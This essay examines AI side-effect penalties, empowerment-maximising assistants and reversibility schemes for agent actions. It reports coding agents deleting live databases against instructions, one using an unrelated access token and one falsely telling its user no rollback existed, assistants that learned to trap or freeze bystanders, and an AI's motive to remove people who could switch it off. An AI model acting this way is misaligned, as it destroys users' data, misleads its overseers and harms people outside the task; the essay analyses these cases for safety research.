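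Even the full penalty works only if the agent looks far enough ahead. Suppose an auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent stays on, with a discount factor of 0.996. Staying on for good is then worth 250 more than being off. But an agent that looks only one step ahead assumes it can still disable the switch at the next step if it does nothing now. It therefore calculates a difference of only 1, and in Turner's tests it disabled the switch.

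### Patterns worth no points

SafeLife is a game based on Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell of a grid comes to life, dies or stays the same depending on how many living neighbours it has. An agent walks around the grid and can create or destroy living cells next to it. These rules don't apply in the eight cells around the agent, so it can wreck a moving pattern just by walking up to it.

Turner's thesis reports four tasks. In three, the agent earns points for keeping grey cells in blue areas, and in the fourth, for removing red cells. Green patterns are worth no points in any task. The side-effect score compares the green cells at the end of a round with where they would have been if the agent had never interfered. A perfect score is 0, and disturbing one pattern typically adds about 4.

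SafeLife has billions of possible states, far too many for an agent to learn random goals of the earlier kind, so Turner and his co-authors used a single auxiliary goal. The agent first wandered at random for 100,000 steps while a neural network learned to compress each view of the grid into one number. Raising that number became the auxiliary goal, though nobody had chosen it for its connection with green patterns. A second network trained for a million steps to estimate how well the agent could raise the number from different situations. The agent then trained on its real task for 3.9 million steps and was penalised whenever an action changed its ability to raise the number.

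The researchers mainly compared their method with PPO, a standard learning algorithm, trained without a penalty. They also trained DQN, another standard algorithm, and a version of their method that used a random projection of the view instead of the compressed number. Another agent received a naive penalty for every cell that differed from its initial state.

| Task | Side effects as a share of PPO's | Reward compared with PPO | Result of the naive penalty |
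|---|---|---|---|
| Keep grey cells alive | 28% | Higher | Few side effects, less reward |
| Keep grey cells alive, more green cells | 63% | Lower | Fewer side effects, less reward |
| Keep grey cells alive, yellow cells appear at random | 39% | 111% | Usually no reward |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | Similar | Far fewer side effects, less reward |

The 28% makes the method look better than it is, because the researchers tuned their settings on that task alone. The other three results are a fairer test, and range from a large reduction to a modest one. In two of the tasks, the naive penalty protected the green patterns better, although it takes no account of options. Little in those tasks changes unless the agent changes it, so penalising every changed cell comes close to penalising the side-effect score directly. When yellow cells appear at random, the naive agent wanders and gets almost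 nothing done.

On AXRP, Turner explained that one arbitrary goal can protect a pattern with no value to the agent because the ability to do one thing tends to go with the ability to do another. Dying, for example, stops an agent from pursuing any goal, and becoming faster helps it pursue almost all of them. His thesis suggests that destroying a pattern makes many goals harder to achieve, so any single goal is likely to be among them. If the compressed number depends even slightly on what is in view near a green pattern, wrecking the pattern changes which numbers the agent can produce later, so the agent avoids the pattern for the same reason that it avoids other lasting changes.

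This explanation is plausible but incomplete. If it were complete, extra auxiliary goals should have helped or made no difference, but the agent did worse with more than two, and the thesis doesn't explain why. The goal was also less arbitrary than it sounds, because compressing the views picks out regularities in what the agent sees. The random projection doesn't pick out these regularities, and it cut side effects substantially in only one task. So the experiments support the narrower claim that a goal which captures some of a world's structure can protect other parts of it.

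### What survives of the bucket of water

The green patterns were easy to score because the researchers had decided that all of them mattered. Stuart_Armstrong's example of a robot and a bucket of water shows the problem when nobody has decided what matters. The water might be worthless, or it might be from the last bath of someone's late husband. Armstrong applied the example to random goals. If some of those goals depend on the water's exact salts or molecules, the robot will avoid even a bucket that nobody wants, but if none do, it may kick over one that somebody treasures.

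Turner replied that kicking the bucket into the pool would disturb most goals, and that the robot runs no real risk by leaving it alone. Armstrong answered that the robot sometimes has to kick it, and only human preferences determine when. Krakovna then said that Turner and Armstrong agree if attainable utility preservation uses information about human preferences to choose its auxiliary goals, but that Armstrong's objection stands if it doesn't.

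She offered two ways to supply the missing information. Designers can lower the weight of the penalty when the task matters more than the bucket, for example when the robot has to put out a fire on the other side of the pool. They can also infer how much weight each state or goal deserves from how people have already arranged the world, without asking anyone. Armstrong agreed that a measure need not capture all human preferences, because people with very different values can often agree on what counts as low impact.

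Donald Hobson, another commenter, tried to avoid relying on human judgement. Suppose someone will later tip the bucket into a nuclear reactor, which will explode if the salts are wrong. The two buckets look alike, but one leads to a large, predictable release of energy, and a robot could be cautious about effects of that size. That caution would prevent the explosion, but it wouldn't help the widow, because spilling the bathwater has no large physical effect.

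Lindner and colleagues describe an AI that runs a chemical plant and is penalised for the mass of waste it releases. It therefore prefers a reaction that releases a small amount of poison to one that releases a larger amount of oxygen. Raising the weight of the penalty only shuts the plant down.

None of these replies refutes Armstrong's central claim that an agent can't distinguish a treasured thing from a worthless one by measuring its own options. By 2021 Krakovna thought it was probably impossible to build a measure that was both useful and free of human values. But the exchange does undermine the idea that designers must first solve the whole problem of human values. To protect people's lives, they might need to specify only that living people count and that nobody can be replaced.

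Turner's broader reply, that the real aim is to stop an agent taking power away from people, is also partly convincing. If people keep control of the robot, the owner of the bathwater can stop it before it spills anything else. That control is a good defence against repeated mistakes, but it does not prevent a first mistake that kills someone.

### A penalty and a motive

In all these experiments, the designers imposed the penalty. An AI that spares people because they may be useful to it later would be acting on a motive of its own, and the two differ most over gains. Turner's thesis analyses an agent that doesn't yet know its goal and has a fixed chance *p* of learning it at each step. Until then, the agent does best by maximising

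$$R'(s) = (1-p)\,\mathbb{E}[R(s)] + p\,\mathbb{E}[V^*_R(s,\gamma)]$$

with a discount of (1 − *p*)γ. The first term is the average reward over the goals it might have, and the second is how well it could pursue them from state *s*. Nothing in this formula penalises a gain in ability. If a death would let the agent do better at most of its possible goals, the second term rises, whereas attainable utility preservation would treat the same increase as a cost. The thesis itself warns that an agent which maximises its own power may stop people from correcting it.

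The motive also has no baseline for what would happen without the agent. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* illustrates the problem with two states, which can stand for the sushi before and after the human eats it. By default, the world moves from the first state to the second and can't return. Suppose the agent may later have to reach either state, with equal probability. Before the human eats the sushi, the agent's expected future reward is (1 + γ)/2, where γ is the discount factor, because the agent is already in one state and one step from the other. Afterwards it is ½, because only the second state can be reached. With γ = 0.9, the reward falls from 0.95 to 0.5 if the human eats the sushi, so the agent stops the human from eating it.

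Krakovna and her co-authors remove this incentive by comparing the agent with an imaginary one that did nothing. If the agent needs *m* steps to complete a future task and the imaginary agent needs *k*, the credit is the smaller of γ<sup>*m*</sup> and γ<sup>*k*</sup>. Keeping the sushi from the human then earns nothing extra. A self-interested agent has no reason to adopt that limit, since the extra options are useful to it. In an addition to her AXRP interview, Krakovna notes that an agent with this incentive may try to control its environment to prevent people from eliminating options. An agent could then harm people because it is trying to preserve options.

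Filan asked Turner why the method measures the robot's lost options when a broken vase seems to be a loss to its owner. Turner said that the robot's options are much easier to specify. He also thought that if people can correct the robot and it can still do what they want, there is a limit to how much their own prospects can worsen. He agreed that the method relies on people being able to correct the robot. Its options can therefore stand in for people's options only while people can still correct it.

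### Larger worlds and more capable agents

There is some reason to expect the protective effect to carry over to larger worlds. The method worked in gridworlds with dozens of states and in SafeLife, which has billions, and it needed fewer auxiliary goals in SafeLife. This is encouraging for designers who want a household robot to stop breaking things. It is much weaker evidence about a capable agent that acts for itself, because the experiments imposed the penalty on the agent and included no people who could respond.

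Greater capability may also make the penalty harder to use. Lindner and colleagues point out that in a chaotic world, almost any action eventually changes the weather and much else. An agent that predicts these consequences well will predict a large impact from everything it does, so it may do nothing. If its designers reduce the penalty to make it act, the agent may no longer avoid serious harm. A more advanced agent might also change how it represents the world, and its designers would then lose control over which differences the penalty counts.

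Schimpf and Fluri, in *Open Problems in Negative Side Effect Minimization*, set three requirements for using side-effect minimisation methods in the real world. A method should have safety guarantees before the agent first acts there, cope with chaos and incomplete information, and allow large impacts when they are beneficial. They argue, without experiments, that relative reachability, attainable utility preservation and the future-task method all fall short, although attainable utility preservation has partial guarantees. Their objection about safety before the agent first acts is still hard to answer, because all three methods need a period of learning, and an agent that learns in the real world could kill someone before it has learned what to avoid.

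Turner and Krakovna had both become more cautious by 2021. Turner told AXRP that even if designers could set a safe limit on an agent's impact, competition would push companies to raise it. For very capable systems, he worried more about an AI taking power than about broken vases. He had turned to the theory of power-seeking, partly to find out why penalties based on random goals had prevented any damage. Krakovna said that SafeLife was the most complex world in which anyone had tried these measures, and that researchers still lacked basic tests in more realistic ones. Later contributions include the 2023 review *Low impact agency* and a 2025 framework by Christov-Moore and colleagues, which included no tests.

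The experiments don't establish how protection changes when an agent can rebuild what it destroys. SafeLife provides limited evidence, since the agent received little penalty for moving crates, because the penalty is small for changes it can easily reverse. A direct test would let the agent restore a green pattern in *k* steps and vary *k*. If the agent broke more patterns as *k* fell, the test would demonstrate in a trained agent the effect predicted by the calculation with the replacement door-keeper. It would be a gentler test than any involving people, because the patterns could be restored exactly.

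## An assistant that widens one person's options and narrows another's

The penalties in those experiments measured what the agent could still do. Designers can instead train an assistant to widen the options of the person it serves. *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics* (Salge and Polani, 2017) proposed something close to this as a substitute for Asimov's fictional laws, with small demonstrations of a robot protecting its human partner. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens to a second person who shares the space. It extends *When Empowerment Disempowers* (Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025).

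### What empowerment measures

In *Empowerment*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv treated the link between an agent's actions and the world as a communication channel. The agent's actions are the input, and the resulting states are the output. Empowerment is the most information the channel can carry. It is 0 bits if every action has the same result, and 1 bit if two actions reliably lead to two different states.

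Yang and colleagues use a simpler version:

$$E_i^H(s;\pi_A) = I\big(A^i_{0:H-1};\,S_H \mid S_0 = s\big)$$

Here *i* is one of the people, $A^i_{0:H-1}$ is that person's actions over the next *H* steps, $S_H$ is the state after those steps, and $\pi_A$ is the assistant's rule for choosing actions. *I* is mutual information, which is how much knowing the person's actions reduces uncertainty about the final state.

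The simpler version uses whatever mix of actions the person takes, whereas the original uses the mix that carries the most information. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012) shows the difference with an agent that has 100 actions, 99 of which have the same outcome. If the agent picks among them evenly, the mutual information is only about 0.05 nats (a unit like the bit, but based on natural logarithms). The original measure gives 0.69 nats, which corresponds to two distinct choices. The simpler version can therefore make a person with one rare way out look almost powerless, though this matters less on a grid with only a few possible moves.

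Suppose a passenger's button decides whether a lift goes to floor 1 or floor 2. An assistant then takes over and picks a floor at random, whatever she presses. Her empowerment over the trip falls from 1 bit to 0. But the assistant can still send her to either floor, and if it can also hand back control, it can reach every state it could reach before. The relative reachability penalty, which counts only the assistant's own losses, would therefore be 0 without discounting.

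Yang and colleagues argue on these grounds that empowerment detects harms that reachability misses. A state can stay reachable because somebody else provides access, even though the person can no longer bring it about through their own actions. They are right about the measures in the earlier experiments, but the important difference is whose actions count. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (2026) restates that, in a world without chance, the original form of empowerment depends only on how many states a person can reach. Reachability calculated from the passenger's own actions would also detect her loss, since her best chance of getting to each floor drops from 1 to ½.

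To measure the harm to a bystander, Yang and colleagues add up the bystander's empowerment over an episode, with later steps counting slightly less, and call the total $J_B$. Disempowerment is then

$$D_B = J_B(\pi_A^{\text{ref}}) - J_B(\pi_A)$$

where $\pi_A^{\text{ref}}$ is a reference assistant. A positive number means that the trained assistant left the bystander with less influence than the reference assistant did. The reference assistant in the experiments is present and acts at random.

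### A user, a bystander and some boxes

The Disempower-Grid test suite puts a user, a bystander and an assistant on a small board with walls and boxes. The main experiment used 5×5 boards. Each person earns a point for reaching a goal square, which then moves. Neither person gains anything from the other's failure. Both follow fixed path-planning rules, and only the assistant learns. It trains for 1.25 million steps, in 50-step episodes.

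The assistant either maximises the user's empowerment without knowing the user's goal, or knows the goal and maximises the user's chance of reaching it. Neither objective includes the bystander.

Yang and colleagues varied the assistant's abilities across four levels. They also built an example layout for each of four sets of abilities. Each layout has the user trapped in a corner and shows how the harm came about.

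| What the assistant can do | What happened in the example layout |
|---|---|
| Walk around, push and pull boxes next to it | It pushed a box that shut the bystander in a hallway, and never pulled it back |
| Walk around and push boxes, but not pull them | It helped the user less than an assistant that could also pull, but disempowered the bystander to a similar degree |
| Move any box, with no body on the board | It could not stand in anyone's way, but still disempowered the bystander by moving boxes |
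| Move any box, and freeze the bystander for four steps | It learned to freeze the bystander, and did so more often as training went on |

In the hallway, the assistant could have helped the user just as much without trapping the bystander, by stepping aside and leaving the box alone. It could also have pulled the box back at any time afterwards, but the bystander stayed shut in because nothing in the objective rewarded doing so. An agent's ability to repair a harm therefore doesn't help the victim unless the agent also has a reason to repair it.

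The last assistant learned to freeze the bystander by maximising only the user's empowerment. The more it froze the bystander, the more empowerment the user had. This is the study's closest parallel to the door-keeper's death, because disabling one person increased what the assistant was trying to maximise.

### More ability, but not steadily more harm

The main experiment used 100 randomly generated layouts at each level of ability. The assistant disempowered the bystander in 27% to 96% of layouts, depending on its level of ability and which of two objectives it had. Both extremes came from assistants that could freeze the bystander, but under different objectives. The rates did not rise steadily as the assistant gained abilities.

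Yang and colleagues suggest that with the right objective, a more capable assistant might help its user while doing less accidental harm. This is a hypothesis, since the rates show that the objective matters but not why. They have better evidence that the harm comes from control over narrow passages rather than from a conflict between people's goals. They made 110 variations of the hallway layout by moving its goals and a key that a person must pick up before entering a goal. An assistant that maximised the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. In the other four, a goal in the hallway itself kept the assistant from pushing the box across.

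There is also a mathematical reason not to expect a steady rise. A new ability cannot lower the best score an assistant could achieve for its user, because the assistant can leave the ability unused, but it can leave the bystander better or worse off. For example, being able to pull boxes may let the assistant free the user without blocking the hallway, or may give it another way to block the hallway, and the objective does not reward one over the other.

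Yang and colleagues prove a theorem about when the harm to the bystander outweighs any incidental benefit. They define a trade-off action as one that, compared with the reference assistant, raises the user's present and future empowerment by at least some set amount and lowers the bystander's by at least $\delta_B$. Let η be how much more often the trained assistant takes such actions, added up over the episode, and let $\epsilon_{\text{out}}$ be the most that the bystander can gain from everything else. The bystander ends up disempowered whenever $\eta\,\delta_B > \epsilon_{\text{out}}$. For example, if the assistant takes three extra trade-off actions that each lower the bystander's empowerment by 0.2 bits, the total loss of 0.6 bits exceeds gains of up to 0.5 bits elsewhere. The theorem mostly adds up gains and losses. It explains why a few harmful acts can be enough, but it does not predict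 how often a more capable assistant will choose them.

The 27% rate may also be low partly because the trained assistant is compared with a random one. A random assistant that can freeze people will sometimes freeze the bystander, so a trained assistant with little use for freezing could look harmless, or even helpful, by doing it less often than chance. Comparing each assistant with an empty square would show how much this lowers the rate.

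The percentages also count layouts with any disempowerment, however small, and the layouts are not a fair sample of all possible boards. The program that generates them surrounds the user with boxes, checks that both people can reach their goals, and keeps the remaining boxes off the bystander's shortest route, so the user starts with much to gain and the bystander with much to lose. The range of 27% to 96% is good evidence that this harm is common on boards of this type, but weak evidence of how common it would be in a hospital or an office.

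These rates did not rise with each level, as they should have if greater capability always led to more harm. The claim that the gap widens with capability is different, because it concerns how many grave harms an agent can cause without any loss to itself. In Disempower-Grid, the assistant's objective gave no weight to the bystander's loss at any level, so the gap could not widen in the experiment. The levels differed in how often the assistant's way of helping the user happened to hurt someone else. A capable agent can be completely indifferent to people and still do them little harm in a particular setting, but that could change with the layout.

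### An assistant that serves both people

Yang and colleagues tried the obvious fix of training another assistant to maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. They tested it on the 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander.

The change largely removed the harm. The paper reports that the bystander's empowerment rose in 52% of these layouts and did not change significantly in the rest. (An appendix gives 51 improved layouts for the same test, which would be 48%.) In the layouts where it rose, it ended only about 2% above its level with a random assistant, so the new objective mostly prevented a loss and added little. The bystander also earned more points than with the original assistant.

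The user earned significantly less reward under the joint objective, but in the original hallway layout still did better than with a random assistant. Yang and colleagues leave open whether this loss is a fault, since an assistant that gives up some of its user's reward to protect a stranger may be better aligned with what society wants. They also doubt that the method would scale well, because the assistant would have to know what actions are available to every bystander.

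As with *Be Considerate*, the protection exists only because the designers added other people's options to the objective.

### From a blocked hallway to a death

The assistant maximised the user's options or the user's success, never its own, so the experiment is an analogy in which the user stands in for an agent that preserves its own options. The analogy is reasonable on the most important point, because both objectives leave out the bystander. It is weaker on motive, because an agent may want a bystander's help later, while the people in these grids have nothing to offer each other.

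The experiment is also limited by how it estimates empowerment. The formula covers the whole state and accounts for how the trained assistant will act. The estimate instead fixes a person's first action, then has everyone move at random, and records only where that person stands after three steps. It therefore reflects the position the assistant has left the bystander in better than it reflects the assistant's continuing control. It could miss a loss like the lift passenger's, which depends on how the assistant will respond to her.

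Turner and colleagues object that any such horizon is arbitrary. With a horizon of three steps, a locked gate five steps away has no effect on the estimate until the person walks closer. Adding up the estimates over an episode reduces this problem, but only if the person gets closer.

High empowerment can also be worthless to the person who has it. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) describes a case in which a person stands in a hub beside a board of switches and wants to enter one of several rooms. A robot can make either the switches or the doors work. With seven switches and ten steps, working switches give the person 10 × log₂ 8 = 30 bits of empowerment over the whole sequence of events, but the person can't enter any of the rooms. With working doors to four rooms, the figure is log₂ 41, or about 5.4 bits. Disempower-Grid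 records only position, so it wouldn't count the switches, but it counts a square that nobody wants to visit the same as the goal square.

No one dies in these grids, and the longest disabling act lasts four steps. Even if someone could die, the measure would not reliably rank death as worse than a temporary freeze. Suppose a bystander's empowerment is 0 while they are frozen or dead and constant otherwise. With the study's episode length of 50 steps and a discount of 0.99 per step, a single four-step freeze at the start removes about 10% of the bystander's total, while a death four steps before the end removes about 6%. The measure ranks the freeze as worse because it doesn't count the dead person's losses after the episode ends. In an episode that never ended, the same freeze would remove 4% and the same death 63%. But if the assistant froze the bystander every four steps from that moment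 on instead of killing them, the loss would be exactly the same as from death.

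## Coding agents that delete records and carry on working

A coding agent is a language model that writes software and runs commands on a user's systems. In July 2025 and April 2026, two of these agents deleted the live databases of small companies. Both agents could still take on other tasks afterward.

### Replit, July 2025

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was testing Replit, a service whose agent builds apps from plain-language instructions. After nine days of work, the agent deleted his live production database, which held real records.

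Lemkin had told the agent not to change anything. Fortune's *AI coding tool Replit wiped database, called it a catastrophic failure* (2025) reports that a "code and action freeze" was in force. heise online's *Artificial intelligence* adds that standing instructions in a file required the agent to get explicit permission before making any changes and to show every proposed change first. *Replit's new release address most of the challenges we hit vibe coding*, published by Lemkin's company, SaaStr, reports eleven separate warnings in capital letters. But Replit's system had no way to enforce a freeze. Lemkin also hadn't realised that the test and live versions of the app shared one database.

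According to Lemkin's screenshots, the agent found what looked like an empty database and ran a command that changed it. Lemkin lost 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles. The agent then told him it had destroyed every version of the database and that he could not roll back. That was false, and Lemkin recovered the data himself. The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database* (2025) says Replit's quick-start guide already described a rollback that covers database changes. SaaStr notes that the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups.

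The false answer nearly made a recoverable loss permanent, because an owner who believes the saved copy is gone has no reason to try restoring it. Lemkin told Fortune that, knowing what he knows now, he would have challenged the answer.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. He promised Lemkin a refund and an investigation (NDTV, 2025). Replit also announced that it would separate test and live databases and restrict the agent to the test databases by default.

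### PocketOS, April 2026

Jer Crane's company, PocketOS, makes software that car rental firms use for bookings, payments and tracking vehicles. Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* describes how, on 24 April 2026, a Cursor coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 found a mismatch in login credentials while working in a test environment. The agent tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, which hosted PocketOS's data. It used an access token from an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web domains and didn't know that it also allowed deletions. The deletion took nine seconds and removed both the live database and its backups.

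Nobody had asked the agent to delete anything. Its rules prohibited guessing. They also prohibited running destructive or irreversible commands in Git, a tool for tracking versions of code, unless the user requested them. Deleting a volume is not a Git command, so the agent acted against the purpose of the second rule without violating its wording.

The newest backup Crane could reach was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect their cars and the rental firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. On Monday he announced that Railway had recovered the data. The recovery was apparently complete, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026).

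Abdelwahab gives Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Customers who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo the deletion, but the API the agent used deleted volumes immediately. Railway has since added the same delay to the API.

### Who lost options

Lemkin couldn't use his records until he found the rollback. Over a weekend, the rental firms couldn't use three months of bookings, and their customers, who had never dealt with the agent, waited at the counter.

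The agents lost few of their own options. They could no longer read the deleted records, but they could still write code, run commands and accept new requests. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data* (2025) reports that Lemkin was using Replit's agent again on 19 July, a day after he publicised the deletion.

The agents did lose some options later, when Replit and Railway changed their systems. But those losses came from people's reactions, as with the guards in the door-keeper example.

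These incidents illustrate the gap, but they don't test the argument that an indifferent AI would spare people to keep its options open, because there is no evidence that either agent weighed its options before the deletion. Replit's agent wrote that it had "panicked", and Cursor's agent listed the rules it had broken, but both were answering questions afterward. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database in 9 seconds"* advises taking such details "with a grain of salt". Replit's agent had already been wrong about the rollback, which is a reason to doubt its account of why it ran the command.

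Researchers could get better evidence by giving an agent the same faulty database many times, telling it in half the runs that its later tasks will need the records, and comparing how often it deletes them in each half. Fewer deletions when the agent is told this would suggest that it takes its own future needs into account.

The recoveries also count against the claim that the gap widens with capability. A restored booking is as good as the original, both for the rental firm and for any machine that reads it. The technology that repairs an agent's loss of records can therefore repair the victim's too, if somebody uses it for that purpose, although it can't restore the time that the rental firms' customers lost that Saturday morning.

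### When concern ends with the session

Coding agents usually work in sessions. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026) observe in *Revisable by Design* that current systems treat each job as a closed transaction, in which the user submits a request and regains control only when the agent finishes or fails. If an agent's concern for the future also ends when the session closes, it has reason to preserve only what it may need before then.

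Suppose each remaining step has a 1% chance of requiring a given set of records. With 500 steps left, the chance that the agent will need them at least once is 1 − 0.99<sup>500</sup>, or about 99%. With 10 steps left, it is just under 10%. After the last step it is zero, so the records have no option value to the agent, although they matter as much to the rental firm as before. Likewise, a planner in the forest example who cared only about the first period would clear the forest at once.

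Later consequences also don't deter an agent with a short horizon. Replit announced its new restrictions within 72 hours, which is quick for a company but too late to influence an agent whose objective covers only an afternoon's work.

Zhai and colleagues distinguish the agent's context (its working record of the task) from the outside world. A developer can always cut the context back to an earlier point, but can only partly reverse what the agent has done to the world. Replit's rollback resets the conversation along with the database, so it can also remove the agent's record of its mistake.

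A short horizon may be less dangerous than it sounds, partly because it weakens some motives for harm. Seizing control of a company's servers takes effort now and brings benefits later, so an agent that doesn't care about later outcomes has less reason to try. Limiting an agent's horizon may therefore be a sensible precaution against power-seeking, even though it gives up most of the protection that option preservation could offer.

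A user may also change the request halfway through. Zhai and colleagues show that an agent can adapt easily if it has only read files or made reversible changes, but may be unable to comply if it has done something irreversible that conflicts with the new request. An agent trained to satisfy whatever its user asks next would have a reason to keep the user's records. This protects the user during the session, but not the rental firms' customers, who never send the agent a request.

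### Classifying actions by whether anyone can undo them

Several papers from 2026 propose sorting an agent's actions before it takes them. Zhai and colleagues use four classes. Reading a file leaves nothing to undo. Creating a file is reversible, because deleting it restores the earlier state. Booking a ticket is compensable if the traveller can cancel for a fee. Deleting the only copy of some data is irreversible.

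*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) turns a similar classification into a numerical check. A person first writes down which actions undo which others. Before the agent changes anything, the program looks for a sequence of steps that would reverse the change. It scores each step between 0 and 1, with irreversible steps scoring 0, and gives the whole sequence the lowest of those scores. For example, if the fee for cancelling a booking counts as a loss of 0.3, cancelling scores at most 0.7. The program blocks anything below 0.8, so it would refuse to make the booking.

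Kang and colleagues tested this check with six models on simulated customer-service tasks for an airline, a retailer and a telecoms company. Average task scores rose in only 8 of the 18 combinations of model and company, and the stronger models often did worse. The scores didn't measure how much harm the check prevented.

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) offers the most useful scheme here because it specifies who must be able to undo the action, a party it calls the principal.

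| Class | What recovery requires | Suggested rule for the agent |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because the action changes nothing outside | Act freely |
| R1, restorable | The principal can put back the exact earlier state | Act, then notify |
| R2, compensable | A known further step reaches an acceptable equivalent at a limited cost | Ask, or stay within an approved budget |
| R3, hard to recover | A human, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask each time |
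| R4, irreversible | Nobody can recall or compensate for the effect | Never act without authorisation |

An action counts as R1 only if somebody has recorded the earlier state in full, the principal can restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the changed state. Crane could not restore his database without Railway, so on 24 April its deletion was at best R3. He alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes. If he had been able to cancel the deletion himself, as Railway's customers now can within 48 hours, he could probably have spared the rental firms most of the trouble.

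The choice of principal can change the class. The deletion of Lemkin's database is R3 if Replit's agent is the principal, because the agent didn't know about the rollback and a human had to step in, but it is closer to R1 if Lemkin is the principal. A scheme based only on what the agent can undo measures irreversibility relative to the agent, so a designer who wants to protect users has to make the users the principal.

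The classes are easier to define than to apply. Waghmare and Sufi labelled 536 software tools, and Sufi then reviewed 150 of them with help from an AI. His ratings matched the draft label for 75 of the 148 tools he rated, and 67 of the other 73 ratings were stricter. Some of the disagreement came from different assumptions about who could carry out the recovery and what outsiders might see. Waghmare and Sufi don't claim that the scheme reduces harm in real use.

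### A file, a message and a payment

The table applies Waghmare and Sufi's scheme to three ordinary actions, with the user as principal.

| Action | Who can undo it | At what cost | By when | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete a private file that has a saved copy | The user | Little | While the copy exists | R1 |
| Delete a file that only the hosting company can recover | The company's staff | Hours or days without the file | Before the company erases its copy | R3 |
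| Send a message to an outsider | Nobody | A correction may limit the damage | Before delivery | R4 |
| Make a payment with agreed refund terms | The user | A known fee | Before the refund period ends | R2 |
| Make a payment that the recipient must agree to return | The recipient | Unknown | Before the recipient spends the money | R3 |

A reversible deletion can become permanent as time passes. According to Replit's *Data recovery*, customers on its Core plan can return a live database to any point in the past seven days. After that, the user has lost the data unless someone kept another copy. Undoing a recovery can be harder than the recovery itself, because only Replit's support staff can bring back the data that a user replaces by restoring a scheduled backup.

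Undoing an agent's edit can also destroy someone else's work. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file and a second writer change it afterwards, then restored the version from before the agent's edit. This erased the second writer's changes in all eight trials. A more careful method tried to merge the versions. It removed the agent's edit and kept the later work in the four trials where the agent and the second writer had changed different paragraphs. In the other four, where both had changed the same line, it stopped and left the file alone.

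The two papers classify sent messages differently. Zhai and colleagues class a sent email as compensable, because the sender can send a correction. Waghmare and Sufi class deliberate delivery to an outsider as irreversible, even if the sender can delete the stored message. A correction is enough if the email gave the wrong time for a meeting, but if an agent emails a woman's diagnosis to her employer, no later message can make the employer forget it. Irreversible is the safer default, because software can't easily tell which kind of message it is sending.

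A payment can cause irreversible harm even though money is interchangeable and can be refunded. Zhai and colleagues count a settled transaction as irreversible, and Waghmare and Sufi warn that a refund doesn't prove that all the consequences were limited. Suppose an agent sends a company's wage money to the wrong supplier on a Thursday, and the supplier returns all of it ten days later. The company has its money back, but its staff weren't paid on Friday and some of them may have missed their rent. To prevent that, the payment had to be reversed by payday, even if the refund terms allowed more time.

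## What an AI loses when the institutions that run it collapse

Both coding agents could take on new work after the deletions because people elsewhere were still running the power stations and data centres they depended on. If those people had died, the agents would soon have stopped. An AI that protects its own options therefore has a strong reason to keep alive the people who power, repair and supply it, but it also has a reason to remove them, because people can switch it off.

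### If everyone died at once

If everyone on Earth suddenly died and the machines were left as they were, an AI could run only as long as it had power. Popular writers have considered much the same situation in zombie outbreaks. The Straight Dope's *When the zombies take over, how long till the electricity fails?* says the time depends on how long each power station can run unattended and how soon enough of them fail to bring down the grid. National Geographic estimates that American power stations would shut down within 24 hours without a continuous supply of fuel, and each shutdown would disturb the voltage for the remaining stations.

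Communications would fail on a similar timescale. According to Practical Engineering (2022), most telecoms facilities have batteries that last 4 to 8 hours, and data centres often have their own generators. *The consequences of large scale blackouts* predicts that even in an ordinary blackout, private traffic would fall sharply after the first 24 hours because drivers couldn't refuel. With everyone dead, nobody would refuel the generators, so most data centres would probably stop within days.

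Other parts of the system would wear out more slowly. According to a commentary in Fortune (2026), data centres and power grids need constant work from electricians, utility crews and technicians, and more than 45% of American infrastructure is already in poor or mediocre condition.

Replacing worn-out chips would be harder still. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* (2026), a debate with Ajeya Cotra, the journalist Timothy B. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears but the machines and textbooks remain. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of workers in Taiwan know things about particular machines that are hard to learn from a book.

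A few computers might outlast the grid, because a chip with its own solar panel doesn't need a power station. An AI running on one, with a pair of capable robots, could scavenge more chips and panels from empty buildings. It would then have to learn to make new parts before the old ones wore out. Even if it succeeded, it would spend a long time with a tiny fraction of the computers it has now.

For an AI like today's, everyone dying would be nearly equivalent to being shut down. That gives an indifferent agent a stronger reason to keep people alive than any of the earlier examples does.

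### How many people the AI needs

This reason covers only the people the AI needs. Cotra guesses that sustaining current AI systems takes tens of millions of people, and Lee agrees. That is at most about 1% of humanity. The full number must be higher, because those workers need food, doctors and roads. Clara Collier, who interviewed both, also finds it hard to separate the chip supply chain from the rest of the economy. Lee expects the work to stay spread around the world, because even if a robot can do 99% of a job at a mine in Chile, somebody still has to be there to do the other 1%.

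Even a generous count leaves out a great many people, such as a retired teacher in a country that makes no chips.

The number of people needed to keep an AI running could also fall to zero. Cotra (2026), in *Self-sufficient AI*, describes a population of AI systems with enough robots, mines, chip factories and power stations to keep copying itself indefinitely if every human died. She thinks this is more likely than not within ten years. Lee puts the chance of it happening within twenty years below 10%. His median is fifty years, and he thinks there is a 10–20% chance that it never happens.

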